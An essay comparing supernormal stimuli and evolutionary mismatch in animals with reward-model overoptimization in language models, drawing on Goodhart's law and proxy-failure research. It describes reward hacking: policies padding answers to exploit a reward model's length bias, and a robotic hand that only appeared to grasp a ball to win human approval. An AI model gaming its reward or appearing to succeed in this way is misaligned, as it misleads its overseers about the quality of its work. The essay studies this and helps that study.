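# Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and reward-model overoptimization: are they the same failure?

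## Evolved rewards and learned reward models as stand-ins for a goal

Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch are ideas from the study of animal and human behaviour. Reward-model overoptimization comes from machine learning and can affect language models, which are programs that write text in reply to requests. In all three, a system pursues a signal that usually accompanies its goal, and can do worse at the goal as a result.

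A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will try to get it back in. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends used this habit to find out what a gull takes for an egg. He and his students carried about two hundred fake eggs to a colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs*, the birds cared little about spots or colour and did not retrieve flat eggs, but went to great trouble to retrieve a large one with rounded corners. Biologists have also seen birds choose an oversized model, which will never hatch, over their own egg.

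In language models, the comparable case is answer length. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second neural network that scores each answer by how likely people are to prefer it. In the data behind *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, and a network trained on such choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Among the 4,000 answers plotted in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), scores rise with length. Training on scores like these makes answers longer. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced most of the gain in reward to longer answers, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

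### Proxies and true goals

The size of the egg and the score from the reward model are both proxies, measurable stand-ins that a system pursues or rewards in place of its true goal. For an organism, the true goal is fitness (success in leaving descendants) or wellbeing. For a language model, it is the quality that people want in its answers. An evolved proxy is an inherited response or reward that tracked fitness in the conditions of a species' past, such as the gull's attraction to large rounded objects or a child's liking for sweetness.

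In this section, saying that something has a goal does not imply that it has intentions. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a general account of how proxies fail, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) note that a peahen may act as if she were trying to raise the fittest possible chicks without having that aim in mind.

John and colleagues argue that a system very often cannot pursue its goal without a proxy, because every system that makes decisions is physical and therefore finite. Many goals cannot be fully observed. A brooding gull can see and feel an eggshell but cannot check whether a living chick of its own is inside, and a developer cannot ask people to judge every answer that a model writes during training. The future cannot be observed either, and a perfect proxy would have to reflect every later consequence of every action. *Proxyeconomics, a theory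 and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of journal editors, who would like to know whether a finding will replicate but must accept or reject the paper long before anyone can tell them.

To choose between options without ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, a system also has to put all its options on one scale. A single number provides that scale but leaves out some information.

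An animal's scale can leave out much of the situation it responds to. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Baerends's teacher, Niko Tinbergen (1948), argued that an innate reaction is never a response to a whole situation, only to a few features of it, which he called sign stimuli. A robin holding a territory will attack a loose tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. Robins seldom encounter red breast feathers except on a rival, so the rule usually works, but it fails when an experimenter presents the feathers alone.

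### Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch

If a rule responds to only a few features, an object can also have those features to a greater degree than anything in nature. Barrett (2016), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, credits Tinbergen with coining the phrase after he and his students built dummies that drew stronger reactions than any natural object did. She defines a supernormal stimulus as one that sets off an instinctive reaction more strongly than the stimulus for which the instinct evolved. By this definition, a stimulus can be supernormal whether or not it harms the animal. A gull that tends a wooden egg for an afternoon loses little unless it lets its own eggs go cold, in which case it loses the brood.

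Learning can also produce this kind of overshooting. Animals that have learned to tell a rewarded cue from an unrewarded one often respond most to a cue that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded cue does. Psychologists call this peak shift. For instance, a rat that gets food for choosing a rectangle over a square may go on to choose a longer, thinner rectangle over the original.

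Evolutionary mismatch concerns the surroundings more than the cue. It is the harm caused by a trait that was adaptive in the past environment but is not in the present one. Sugar is a clear example. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes the taste for sweet things as an if–then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. Where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, people who followed the rule got the calories before someone or something else did. Such traits take thousands of generations to change, and the food supply has changed much faster. People still have the taste, but now live among drinks and sweets that provide the sweetness without the fruit.

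Scholars define evolutionary mismatch in different ways. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, gives a genetic definition, on which mismatch occurs when a new environment no longer favours gene variants that used to be adaptive. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* gives a functional one, on which mismatch is any departure from the ancestral environment that prevents a trait from doing the job for which selection kept it, or makes it do that job badly. The two definitions can classify the same trait differently. If sugar does most of its harm after people have had their children, selection may hardly act against a sweet tooth, so there would be little mismatch on the genetic definition. On the functional definition, the taste is mismatched as soon as it stops steering people towards nourishment.

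Sugar is an example of both a supernormal stimulus and evolutionary mismatch, because a boiled sweet is sweeter than the fruit that the taste evolved for, and abundant sugar is new. But mismatch can occur without an exaggerated cue. John and colleagues give the example of gaining weight easily, which once helped the body store energy for hard times.

### Making and using a reward model

The process starts with a language model trained on large amounts of text and, in Gao and colleagues' set-up, on sample answers written by people. For any request, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Asked to name a primary colour, one policy might answer "red" half the time, "blue" a third of the time and "yellow" the rest.

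People then read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The reward model, which is typically a language model with one extra output, learns to predict their choices. That output is a single number, the score *r*, and the usual formula turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

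Equal scores give even odds, a one-point lead gives a 73% probability and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0.

This procedure doesn't give the network people's reasons for preferring an answer, so the network can use any feature that helps predict their choice. When the longer answer wins 58% of the time, a network that ranked answers by length alone would get 58% of the pairs right without using any information about what the answers meant.

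Developers can use the reward model to get higher-scoring answers through best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the policy may routinely write answers that it would hardly ever have written at the start.

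Either method moves the answers away from where they began, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far. For each answer *y*, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then averages over the answers that the new policy gives:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{init}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{init}(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy used to give two answers equally often and now always gives one of them, it has moved by log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

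For best-of-*n*, the distance depends only on *n*. If all the answers a policy could give are ranked by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, keeping the best of *n* multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u* by *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers kept gives a distance of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 nats for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand.

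KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but not in what direction. A policy that began writing "large" instead of "big" would show some divergence without being any better or worse. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly two different methods have optimized against a reward model, though it works well for tracking a single method over time.

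### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

As training changes a policy, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. A case is off-distribution when it falls outside the range on which a proxy evolved or was trained. If a reward model was trained on answers of up to 300 words, a 3,000-word answer is off-distribution, and its score may mean very little. A gull is in a similar position when it responds to a dummy egg bigger than any a gull has ever laid.

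Economists described a version of this problem before computer scientists did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits this wording to Strathern, while Gao and colleagues trace it to Hoskin. For example, when French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the money. These residents gamed the bounty deliberately, but John and colleagues cite machine learning as evidence that the law does not depend on such intent, and that optimizing a proxy is enough.

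Manheim and Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds in 2018, and Gao and colleagues suspect that one of them, extremal Goodhart, causes most of the harm when developers optimize heavily against a reward model. In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy values occur under conditions where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if the proxy is length, going from 50 words to 200 may well make an answer fuller, but going from 2,000 to 8,000 probably pads it.

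Overoptimization is the stage at which pushing the proxy higher lowers the true goal. To find where it begins, researchers need to measure the true goal, but asking people repeatedly is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a large, fixed reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. Smaller reward models trained on its labels served as the proxies. A policy is overoptimized when its proxy score keeps rising while its gold reward falls.

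The gold reward is also a stand-in for what people want. People sometimes choose what only looks right. For example, a robotic hand trained on human judgements learned to position itself so that it appeared to grasp a ball. An experiment in which a network replaces the human judges does not measure this gap between what people choose and what they want.

The gull and the language model each follow a proxy beyond the range where it works, and there are three views of how much else they share. John and colleagues argue that such cases are the same failure, a risk in any system that rewards or selects using an imperfect measure of its goal. A second view attributes the evolved failures to a changed environment, because the animal's proxy was reliable where it evolved, whereas training alone can push a policy beyond the range where its reward model is reliable, even if the environment stays the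 same. A third view is that the comparison is drawn at the wrong level, because natural selection shaped the whole animal, including its preferences, and so is more like the entire training of a language model than like the reward model.

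## The case that both are one failure

The likeness between a gull's wooden egg and a language model's padded answer proves little by itself, because similar failures can have different causes. Calling them one failure requires a mechanism that they share. John and colleagues propose one in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and call it proxy failure. When a system pursues a goal by optimizing an imperfect proxy in a complex enough environment, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. Any divergence counts as proxy failure, even a slight one.

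The four authors work in neuroscience, economics, ecology and the study of science itself, and they recall meeting almost weekly for over three years before they felt confident that they were talking about the same thing. The journal published their article with 20 commentaries, some of which dispute its examples, and the authors' reply.

### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

In this account, a regulator is anything that appears to have a goal and pursues it by rewarding or selecting agents. The proxy is the property of the agents that it uses to decide which to reward or select. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and wanted fewer rats. The residents were its agents, and it paid them for each rat tail.

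None of these roles requires a mind. An agent can be an embryo or a habit, as long as it has more than one way to produce the proxy and the regulator's feedback can change which one prevails. A regulator in one system can also be an agent in another. Peahens, for example, choose among peacocks and also compete with one another.

A regulator must use a proxy because its goal is hidden, the future is unknown and it needs a single scale, a combination that John and colleagues call the limits of legibility, prediction and choice. The scale does not have to exist as a number anywhere. Economists infer a shopper's preferences from what the shopper buys, and a biologist can infer a peahen's preferences from the males she accepts.

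Using a proxy creates pressure towards failure when the regulator's feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents, and the system also contains many causal routes to the proxy that bypass the goal. Both conditions held in Hanoi. The bounty was the same whether a resident had killed the rat, let it go without its tail or bred it at home, so people had reason to take the easiest route. Routes that serve only the proxy are often the easiest, because they skip the work of achieving the goal. Useful work that produced no tails, such as sealing a sewer, earned nothing.

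Random mutation or random sampling will eventually find such a route without any cleverness, and selection on the proxy will then keep it. John and colleagues also expect more complex systems to contain more of these routes, though they concede that no one has tested this rigorously.

The best argument for grouping organisms with machines is that any proxy can reflect only a finite set of conditions. An organism's proxies reflect its ancestral environment, and an AI system's reflect its training environment. Later conditions can vary without limit, so even random change should tend to weaken the link between proxy and goal. Optimization weakens it more, because it steers the search towards cases where the proxy is high for the wrong reasons. On this view, a sweet tooth and a reward model are in the same position, since both now face off-distribution cases that are there because they score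 well.

### Four cases in the same roles

| Case | Regulator | True goal | Agents | Proxy | A route that bypasses the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | the organism | nutrition | the brain's representations of foods | sweet taste | sweetness without the rest of the food |
| Red plumage | females choosing a mate | a fit mate | males | redness | feather structure that deepens the colour |
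| Dopamine | the brain circuits that set priorities | the organism's fitness or wellbeing | competing plans and habits | dopamine signals | a drug that acts on dopamine directly |
| Reward model | the training procedure | the quality people want | the policy's possible answers | the reward model's score | extra length |

The roles for sweetness, plumage and dopamine come from John and colleagues. They assign the roles for machine learning more generally, with an objective function as the proxy and possible strategies as the agents. The bottom row applies the same scheme to a reward model.

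Sugar molecules fit the taste receptor for sweetness roughly as a key fits a lock, and a good fit starts a signal that the brain treats as a sign of nourishment. Other molecules can fit too. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a drink can be very sweet and contain almost no energy.

Plumage is a less familiar case. Pigments called carotenoids make many birds' feathers red, orange or yellow, and females of many species prefer redder males. Biologists have often treated the colour as an honest signal of quality, either because producing it is a burden on the male or because it depends on his metabolism. But a male can look redder without more pigment. Carotenoids absorb mainly blue light, but when light takes a longer path through the pigment, it also loses more green and yellow, so the reflected light is redder. According to *The carotenoid redshift*,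 anything that makes light meet the pigment more often makes the feather redder, including tiny structures inside it that scatter light.

The yellow of American goldfinches depends heavily on feather structure. When Shawkey and Hill cancelled the scattering, the bright yellow feathers turned "nearly transparent with a faint yellow cast". *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* (McCoy, Shultz and colleagues, 2021) reports structures that strengthen carotenoid colour in another family of songbirds. *Hidden white and black feather layers enhance plumage coloration in tanagers* describes a white or black layer underneath the coloured feathers that changes how the colour looks from outside.

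John and colleagues conclude that males can game the signal because females cannot always tell what produces the red. The optical evidence is good, but it shows only that redness can increase without extra pigment. It does not show whether females who choose such males get worse mates. If only healthy males could grow the structures that increase redness, redness would still be informative.

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that John and colleagues describe as one of the brain's proxies for value. Bursts of it accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the plans and habits that led to them, which then take up more of the brain's limited time and attention. Many addictive drugs act on this signal directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking the drug whether or not the drug benefits the person. Repeated use also dulls the response to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and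 finds food and company less rewarding. These findings are well established, but John and colleagues believe they are the first to apply the idea of proxy failure to the brain.

Training a language model makes high-scoring answers more likely and other answers less likely, much as a habit that takes up more of a person's attention leaves less for other habits. Making an answer longer is one easy way to raise its score.

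### What happens when something selects the regulator

John and colleagues argue that a proxy stays closer to its goal when some further process selects among the regulators. If a company rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make, the staff may respond with short, useless calls, but a company that lets this go too far will go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory, which had no competitors to take its customers. Officials rewarded the factory for the number of nails and got millions of flimsy ones, then rewarded it for weight and got one immense nail.

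In birds, natural selection takes the place of the market. If females who respond to counterfeit colour have weaker young, selection should favour females who respond to something harder to fake. In his commentary, Keith Harris argues that the outcome depends on three rates: how fast females' preferences change, how fast males invest more in the signal, and how fast the cost of making the signal falls. A costly signal can stay honest if preferences change much faster than signals inflate and the cost stays fixed. If the cost falls faster than investment rises, even a costly signal tends to inflate. Feathers that produce more red from the same pigment lower this cost.

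Regulators can respond to inflation by requiring more of the proxy, which starts another round of inflation. John and colleagues call this cycle the proxy treadmill and give the example of primate pregnancy, in which mothers' bodies once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, mothers evolved to require more of it, and embryos now make enormous quantities of the mimic to survive.

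Natural selection takes generations to make any correction. Ainslie, another commentator, mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, and takes it as a sign that selection is working on such rewards. Until the correction happens, people have to rely on self-control, custom and law.

A reward model undergoes no selection during a training run. Only the developers check it, and they can compare the policy's answers with fresh human judgements, stop early or train a new reward model. If the unifying view is right, the damage in any of these systems should depend partly on how quickly something corrects the regulator.

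### Four ways for a proxy to break

A general pressure can still work in several ways, and calling a sweet tooth and a reward model one failure would be misleading if they fail in different ways. Scott Garrabrant opens *Goodhart Taxonomy* by warning that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon". He distinguishes four effects and illustrates them with examples about height and basketball.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest proxy value is selecting partly for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches in Garrabrant's example. This effect is unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact, but it is the mildest form of Goodhart's law because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best guess.

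Causal Goodhart occurs when proxy and goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as when someone takes up basketball to grow taller. Answer length may be such a proxy. Gao and colleagues explain that if informative answers also tend to be long, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and optimizing against that model then gives longer answers that are no better.

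In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with a different goal exploits the proxy. Hopeful players lie about their height, and residents of Hanoi breed rats.

Garrabrant's fourth effect, extremal Goodhart, has Robert Wadlow as its example, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant's other example is sugar, which people now eat in amounts far beyond those at which it went with nutrition and survival. (Whether sugar belongs under Goodhart's law at all is a matter of dispute.)

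Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version, in which a proxy *x* and a goal *y* are correlated and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He discards every point outside a circle centred on the origin, which represents the limit of what is possible. He doesn't specify the correlation or the radius. If they are 0.8 and 4, the average goal follows the trend line *y* = 0.8*x* away from the edge, but the goal can never exceed √(16 − *x*²).

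| Proxy *x* | Goal on the trend line | Highest goal the circle allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 3.46 |
| 3.12 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.94 |
| 3.8 | 3.04 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0 |

The trend line meets the circle where *x*² + (0.8*x*)² = 16, near *x* = 3.1 and *y* = 2.5. Beyond that point, the trend line's goal values lie outside the circle. At a proxy of 3.8, the goal cannot exceed 1.25. At 4, the highest possible proxy value, the only point has a goal of 0, the average for the whole cloud. Without the circle, only the regressional effect would remain, and the expected goal at a proxy of 3.8 would be 3.04, which is less than the proxy but more than at any lower proxy value.

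Studying ordinary points would give no warning of this, because so few points lie near the edge that they barely affect the correlation. The average goal peaks at a proxy of about 2.9, and only about one point in 1,200 lies above that. About one in 70 million has a proxy above 3.8. A random search would therefore need an enormous number of draws to do real harm. Reinforcement learning can reach these extremes sooner, because each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common before the next round draws from them. A biologist can expose a gull to an extreme stimulus immediately by making an artificial egg.

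*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that a sharp change at the extreme is harder to anticipate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides extremal Goodhart into two cases. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate enough in the range where people observed it, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond a certain point, as when an instrument reads too low because the wind exceeds what it was built for. "Longer is better", learned from short answers, and "sweeter is better", which selection shaped on fruit, both look like the first case.

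A proxy can also do harm without any boundary. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law results. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the highest proxy values. So two systems with noisy proxies can fare quite differently under heavy optimization, depending on how their errors are distributed.

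John and colleagues include all four effects in their own account. They class regressional and extremal Goodhart as errors of inference and the other two as results of acting on the world, and add that the difference fades once a system acts on its faulty inference. Their mechanism is therefore very general, but it loses a useful distinction, because the effects call for different remedies. Garrabrant would still take the highest proxy value when the problem is only regressional, but would avoid the highest values when it is extremal. The claim that two cases are one failure is therefore most convincing when they fall under the same effect. Sugar and heavily optimized reward models may well both be extremal, since Garrabrant classes sugar that way and Gao and colleagues suspect the same of reward models.

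### Whose failure is it?

Every row of the table of roles names a goal, and some commentators ask who decides what that goal is. Pernu argues that "failure" depends on the observer. People call addiction a failure because they judge it by the addict's long-term goals, but the dopamine system is working normally, and an addict who is happy with the drug may see no failure. Pernu would stop describing such cases in terms of goals and agents and would describe them as control systems that adjust to one another, where the larger system that contains them determines which is in control.

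In their reply, John and colleagues agree that proxy failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and say that many disputes about examples come from assuming that only one goal can be correct. But they disagree that the larger system should always decide which goal counts. When a market raises profits by selling addictive products, the buyers' goals seem to matter more than the market's. John and colleagues also doubt that control theory gets rid of goals, since a controller's target state is itself a goal.

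The unifying claim still has content despite Pernu's point, because once someone has chosen the goal, whether the proxy still tracks it is a question of fact. But the choice of goal can change whether something counts as a failure, especially for humans. Ainslie notes that birth control can raise people's welfare while reducing how many children they have. People choose aspartame precisely because it defeats the purpose for which the sweet receptor evolved, and John and colleagues treat this as people exploiting a proxy failure to serve their own goals. With language models, the goal comes from people, so evolutionary fitness is not a competing goal.

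Nonacs objects on biological grounds to one of John and colleagues' examples, runaway sexual selection, which follows an argument by Ronald Fisher. Once most peahens prefer long tails, a hen who picks a short-tailed male will have short-tailed sons whom few females want. The preference can therefore persist even if long tails are no sign of health and make males easier to catch. Nonacs argues that a peahen's goal, in evolutionary terms, is to have as many grandchildren as possible. A long-tailed son provides them, so tail length is an accurate proxy for that goal and has not failed.

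Nonacs makes the same argument about marsupials. An opossum can give birth to more young than she has teats, and one observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues argue that this race favours strong forearms at the expense of general health. Nonacs replies that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat if it then dies before it can breed. Selection should therefore settle on the balance that gives the newborn the best chance of becoming a mother, which is also what its own mother needs.

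John and colleagues call Nonacs's view of the peahen completely valid, but they still want to ask whether a signal reflects anything beyond its own popularity. They imagine a second population of peafowl on another island, where predators catch males with long tails and runaway selection for longer tails never starts. Those birds would waste less energy on display and have greater average fitness. A newborn marsupial has to win the race to a teat before it can become a mother, but if every newborn's front paws were half the size, the same ones would win and all would save energy.

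If an organism's true goal is to leave descendants, Nonacs is right about tails. A trait that brings a hen more grandchildren is not a failure for her, however much it harms the population. The same reasoning weakens the case that red plumage is a failure, because sons who inherit the light-trapping feathers may also be attractive to the next generation of females. It does not apply to the other cases, because other people's liking for sweets does not make them nourishing, and a padded answer does not become useful when more reward models score it highly.

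### When maximizing a proxy does harm

John and colleagues admit that they do not know what a formal model of their mechanism would look like. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* supplies part of one, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine when maximizing a proxy makes things worse. In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all the features, and the proxy on only some. Each feature has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once.

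In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits down to its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources for a feature the proxy counts, so the proxy could still be raised.

Optimizing a proxy can raise true utility even when it eliminates the features the proxy omits. Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is *x* + *y*, and resources allow any state in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, maximizing it leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that started with both features at 3, and so with a utility of 6, but a slight gain for one that started with both at 2, and so with a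 utility of 4.

The loss can also take time to appear. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, there are enough spare resources to raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, and true utility rises to about 6.6. Any further rise in happiness requires reducing beauty, and true utility then falls. This rise and fall defines overoptimization.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition shows that the proxy would do harm if the omitted features could fall low enough, but in practice they may not be able to. It also excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Whenever this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. A weaker condition,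 Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state keeps some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state but may still be an improvement.

This gives the unifying view a test that doesn't depend on whether the system is alive. Sweetness meets Actual Balance if a diet with no protein or vitamins is worse than the person's original diet, however sweet it is. A reward model that gives no weight to accuracy meets it if answers with no accuracy are worse than the starting policy's. A gull meets it if a dummy egg displaces the gull's own eggs, but not if the gull sits on both.

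However, Neth's result only covers where maximization ends up, not how fast it gets there, and few eaters or gulls push a proxy to its limit. Neth suggests that people can avoid much of the harm by stopping when true utility starts to fall, but they would have to notice the fall, and people often use a proxy because they cannot measure the goal.

The reply to the commentaries also introduces a distinction that bears on whether the evolved cases belong here. John and colleagues call a failure closed if optimizing the proxy makes it a worse guide, and open if the proxy is poor for reasons outside that process. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. Their original definition covered only closed failures. Training against a reward model fits that definition well, since further training carries the policy beyond the range where the scores are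 reliable. A gull that retrieves a biologist's dummy did nothing to create the dummy, so its failure looks open. Sugar is harder to place, because no single eater changed the food supply, but millions of customers together reward the companies that did.

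## The case that the evolved failures come from a changed environment

Many biologists explain failures like the gull's without mentioning optimization. In their account, an animal responds to the same cues as its ancestors did, but its surroundings have changed, often because of people, and cues that used to lead to food, mates or safety now lead to worse outcomes. A language model's answers, by contrast, can get worse during training while the requests and the readers stay the same.

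### Old environments and new ones

Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, describe a mismatch using a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and a new environment (E2). To demonstrate a mismatch, a researcher has to show that T does more harm to fitness or wellbeing in E2 than it did in E1. T need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, perhaps because fear wastes effort or because selection no longer removes the mutations that weaken it. Either way, their fearlessness becomes disastrous when predatory mammals arrive.

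No proxy is involved in the failure of the island birds, or in that of RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon from the air. RuBisCO evolved when the atmosphere held almost no oxygen, and it reacts with oxygen in a way that harms the organism. Plants have evolved ways to limit the damage, but they still use the enzyme. If cases like these are typical, optimization is not needed to explain why an evolved trait goes wrong.

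Other mismatches do involve a cue that an animal pursues. Light reflected from water is polarized, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and flying aquatic insects use this to find ponds. Horváth and his colleagues measured the light from solar panels and let several species choose where to land. According to Lloyd and colleagues, the panels were a stronger stimulus than water, and the insects preferred them and even laid eggs on them. White borders that did not polarize light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. The panels were a supernormal stimulus, though their makers had not meant to attract insects.

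Conservation biologists call such cases evolutionary traps. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, use the term for any decision based on a cue that no longer predicts its usual outcome, and call it an ecological trap when the decision is about where to live. A cue can stop predicting its usual outcome without becoming any stronger. Andean bears, for example, settle in good habitat where poachers hunt them. The habitat looks as good as ever, but living in it has become more dangerous.

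Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, distinguish severe traps, in which animals prefer the option that is worse for them, from equal-preference traps, in which they don't distinguish it from a better one. They searched 594 papers and found 43, covering 100 species, that demonstrated a trap by measuring both the animals' preference and its harm to survival or reproduction. They also list 13 examples with possible remedies, most of which involve by-products of lighting, building, logging, hunting or farming. Only two came from efforts to help the animal, by putting up nest boxes for songbirds and by improving the places where salmon spawn. Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, identified introduced species as a leading cause of traps. In these cases, the animal often fails to avoid a new predator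 or disease, which is hard to describe as the pursuit of a proxy.

### The beetles and the beer bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle near Dongara, in Western Australia. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large, golden brown and flightless. The bottle, a squat type called a stubby, was also golden brown and had small bumps near its base. Crew explains in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that these bumps reflected light the same way as the bumps on a beetle's wing cases.

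Gwynne and Rentz put four stubbies on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted male beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed them. One male kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch from the same bottle. The males ignored bottles that still had beer in them, so beer was not the attraction. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*. Rentz recalls on his blog, Bunyipco (2011), testing bottles of various colours, sizes and shapes and finding that only the stubby attracted beetles.

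In their 1983 paper, Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the stubby, a brown beer bottle, was a "supernormal releaser" of mating behaviour in beetles. But no person or process had selected the bottles for attracting beetles. The brewers were selling beer to people, and the drinkers were throwing away their empties. If the brewers had chosen green glass, nothing would have pushed the colour back towards brown.

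The males' lack of discrimination makes sense in the environment where it evolved. A male who passes over a female loses a chance to breed, while one who courts a pebble probably loses only some time, so selection should have favoured males who are easily fooled. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, to predict which animals will make such mistakes with unfamiliar things. Nothing selected for an upper limit on size or shine either, because the bush contained nothing bigger and shinier than a female that a male could mistake for one.

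The evidence that the bottles harmed the species is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Robertson and Blumstein describe a severe trap in which males ignored fertile females nearby. The trials showed that males accept a stubby, but they compared bottles only with other bottles, so they did not test whether males prefer one to a female. Mitchell (2016) reports in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* that the bottles were not thought to threaten the species' survival, because vast areas of bush had none. Rentz considers the loss of habitat to farming and mining a far worse threat.

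Accounts also conflict on how the trap ended. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the brewers removed the bumps when they learned about the beetles. Rentz remembers suggesting a change to the Swan Brewing Company and never getting an answer, though the bumps eventually disappeared. Mitchell calls the brewery's concern for the beetles a rumour.

The male beetle selects on a proxy, since he looks for whatever most resembles a female. Someone who thinks that all these failures are the same could therefore call him a searcher, but his choice doesn't change what is available to choose from. Suppose a male comes across 19 females and one bottle. If he can't tell the bottle from a female, he picks it 5% of the time. If the bottle attracts him ten times as strongly as any one female, he picks it 34% of the time. Either way, the next male will face the same 19 females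 and bottle.

Reinforcement learning can increase the supply of answers that exploit a reward model's bias. Suppose a policy pads 5% of its answers, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a padded answer by ten. The policy pads 34% of its answers after one round, which matches the beetle's error rate, then 84% after two rounds and 98% after three. These numbers are invented, but they show how a bias that makes a beetle miss some chances to mate can come to affect nearly all of a policy's answers.

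For the same reason, a remedy should last longer when nobody is searching. Once the bottles had lost their bumps, there was no pressure to bring the bumps back. In 2015, rangers in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of male beetles trying to mate with bright orange safety equipment, including traffic cones and vests, but the equipment had not become more attractive to beetles in response to the change in the bottles. If developers correct a reward model's bias towards length, however, training will still favour any other feature that the model overrates.

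### The argument about sugar

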